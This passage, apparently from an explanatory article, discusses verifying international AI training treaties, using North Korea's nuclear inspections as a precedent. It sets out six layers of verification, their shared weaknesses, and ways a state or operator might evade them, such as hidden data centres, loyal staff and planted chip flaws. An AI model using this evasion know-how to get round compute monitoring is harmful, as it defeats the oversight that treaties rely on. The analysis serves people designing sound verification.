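In February 1993 the agency formally demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had accepted inspections. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the United Nations Security Council.

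Because the agency had a right of access, it could treat the refusal itself as a violation and did not have to prove what the two sites contained. Baker and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. A refusal to cooperate would count as a violation of procedure, and a verifier could presume that it hid something worse. This would prevent an operator from escaping simply by withholding evidence.

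But inspectors can't tell from a refusal how large the violation is. Outside estimates of the hidden plutonium ran as high as one or two bombs' worth, and nobody has settled the figure. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods that would have shown the reactor's history. As with the sanctioned tankers, detection did not lead to enforcement, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

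The inspectors in this case also depended on physical evidence. North Korea could not clean every particle from its plant, and it may not have known how much the particles would reveal. A computation leaves no similar residue once the operator has erased the chips' memory, so verifiers of AI rules would have to collect most of their evidence while the work was running, or force the operator to commit to a record at the time.

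### Six layers for AI

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four verification tasks, so it could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | What it would do | Who controls the data | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the work they did | The operator, unless the hardware resists tampering | Chipmakers sell partial versions, with known weaknesses |
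| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | Both sides, through a device that each has examined | Designs |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and similar signals, and trusted chips re-run samples of the work | The verifier, if the operator can't reach the meters | Tests on single chips and in simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Employees | Some national and EU channels, but none for a treaty |
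| Interviews | Verifiers question staff within an agreed scope | Employees, whom the operator may coach | An established method elsewhere, which needs an agreement |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | The state that collects it | In use, with unknown coverage |

The chip features would give the clearest view of what a chip did, because the other five layers provide only indirect evidence. Signed certificates from the chip would show which code and data produced a given model. A chip could also stop working unless it regularly received a fresh licence. However, this layer depends on hardware that the operator owns and that companies in the operator's state may have designed.

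Taps and sensors avoid this by separating the equipment that does the work from the equipment that checks it. Engineers could add them to existing chips and design them for security rather than speed. The most revealing taps would have to record traffic between individual chips, which would require redesigning connections that are often part of the chip package. Taps farther from the chips record only part of the traffic, and they cannot read encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key. Precise power accounting might need a sensor on every chip, or millions of sensors in total.

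The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. They work because large projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^287, or 94 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent.

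Automation tends to make project teams smaller. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. They point out that a cheating party could remove this training, but someone would have to do it, and that person could reveal it.

They conclude that the technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, and that it is unclear how reliable the layers based on people are. Scher and Thiergart similarly found that most of the methods they reviewed need years of development, but argue that physical inspection can often take their place. Despite later work on power meters and cable taps, tamper-resistant hardware and trials in real data centres are still needed.

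### How independent are the layers?

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent", and the value of having six depends on this claim. Suppose each layer misses half of all violations. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all six miss the same violation is:

0.5^6 = 1.6%

Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the cheat has found one weakness that defeats all six at once. The chance of missing the violation becomes:

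0.10 + 0.90 × 0.016 = 11.4%

Nobody has measured either rate, so the 50 and 10 percent are only illustrations. But whatever the true rates are, adding layers can't push the result below the chance of a shared failure.

| Number of layers, each missing half | Missed if failures are unrelated | Missed with a 10% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 11.4% |
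| 12 | 0.02% | 10.0% |

Doubling the layers from six to twelve would lower the last figure, 11.4 percent, by little more than one percentage point. Halving the chance of a shared failure from 10 to 5 percent would lower it to 6.5 percent.

Several weaknesses could plausibly defeat more than one layer of verification. The most serious is an undeclared data centre, because whistleblower programmes, interviews, taps and meters reach mainly the sites and employers that the verifier knows about. Any old chips hidden there would also lack the newest security features. Baker and colleagues would close this gap by tracking chips from the factory or locking them so that they work only under licence. But even locking requires first finding the factories, and perhaps older clusters, so one bad count of the world's chips could weaken both remedies.

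Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much of intelligence work also draw on the same group of people, so a government can weaken all three at once by staffing a secret project with a few loyal engineers and watching them closely. If the three layers based on people always failed together, and so did the three technical ones, six layers would protect no better than two, and the miss rate would be 25 percent.

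The technical layers also share equipment. To re-run an operator's work, a verifier may want the same type of chip as the operator. A flaw planted in that chip's design could then affect both the chips under inspection and the machines that check them. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator convert its code to run on hardware from the verifier's own suppliers, which would expose many such flaws. They accept in their appendix that technical methods share many of the same security problems, from firmware to manufacturing.

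Finally, all six layers are designed to detect projects that use thousands of chips for months. If better algorithms let a developer defeat the purpose of a rule with a few hundred chips, the verifier might detect the work and have no reason to object.

The layers of verification can also protect each other, which would make shared failures rarer. A state that wanted to plant a flaw in a chip would need help from designers or factory staff, any of whom could leak. One of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said that changing an existing chip's design normally takes several rounds of approval. These safeguards are more reassuring against a company acting alone than against a state that controls the company, the factory and the courts.

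The six layers are better described as two or three groups. A verifier that already has two technical methods would probably gain most from adding a method from a different group.

### Secrets and power

Governments and companies have serious reasons to refuse such inspections. An inspector who can confirm how a rival trained a model may learn how to copy it. A body that can switch off chips has power over everyone who depends on those chips. Baker and colleagues accept that unrestrained verification could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power.

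Arms control offers a partial precedent. The US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, an annex to START, barred each side from publishing the other's telemetry unless both agreed. This kept the data from third countries but not from the main rival, which received the tapes. An AI developer fears its main rival in particular, because a rival that steals a model's weights can run the model, whereas missile test data don't provide a working missile.

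Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to receive only a short result, perhaps a pass or a fail, from the trusted machines that test models and re-run work. The operator would block radio signals from the room and search people as they leave. Someone could still take a bribe, but companies already run that risk in their own data centres.

The taps and sensors could contain a hidden spying function, and the operator could tamper with them, so both sides need protection. All sides would use one simple, public design. The operator would keep the devices off the internet, scan them and take a random sample apart, while the verifier would inspect a sample for tampering.

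Inspectors in North Korea learned the most by following up a surprising result, which a fixed test with a yes-or-no answer doesn't allow. Human auditors could investigate more freely, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues consider isolating volunteer auditors or using AI systems whose memory the parties could wipe afterwards. Using AI would require the parties to agree on a system they both trusted, which may be as hard as agreeing on a chip.

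The choice of verifier involves a similar trade-off. Companies and states may trust a neutral body not to steal from them, but it would lack the intelligence services of a major power. A state with those services has more reason to abuse its access. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national office hires citizens of third countries to carry out interviews.

On power, their best reply is that a verifier does not need control over the chips it monitors. Some of the operator's own chips could issue the licences that keep its other chips running, while the verifier observed every licence. The verifier would know which chips were working but could not stop them. If a treaty included a remote off switch, it could require several parties to approve its use. This would guard against one government abusing the switch, but it would also let a cheating party's ally block it.

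They also limit verification to very large projects, which leaves universities, small companies and private computers alone. That limit protects privacy now, but it may not last. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, governments will have to choose between inspecting many more people and accepting more violations. Baker and colleagues doubt that any scheme could prevent violations indefinitely, and see verification as a way to watch the most capable systems and gain time to prepare defences against them.

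### No treaty yet

As of December 2026, no treaty limits the training of powerful AI or gives inspectors a right to enter data centres. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries report on their own compliance with it.

The detailed proposals come from researchers and advocates. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight of them, including those by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart:

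| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | 7 |
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5 |
| Security features in chips | 4 |
| Remote off switches | 4 |
| Re-running declared work | 3 |
| Inspections of chip factories | 3 |
| Detection of illegal chip trade | 2 |

Inspectors and registries are the most common measures in the proposals, and they are close to what nuclear and missile treaties used. Only three proposals include re-running declared work, one of the strongest checks on a false declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals focus more on chips already under monitoring than on new chips that escape it or on hidden sites.

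One of the eight, a draft agreement that Aaron Scher and other researchers published in 2025, would require owners to switch off any group of chips whose activity verifiers can't establish. The verifiers would then check that the chips stay off. The operator's records would matter much less, because it is easier to confirm that a machine has no power than what it is calculating. But governments would have to accept idle machines worth billions of dollars whenever the evidence was unclear. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, provided they had "substantial political will".
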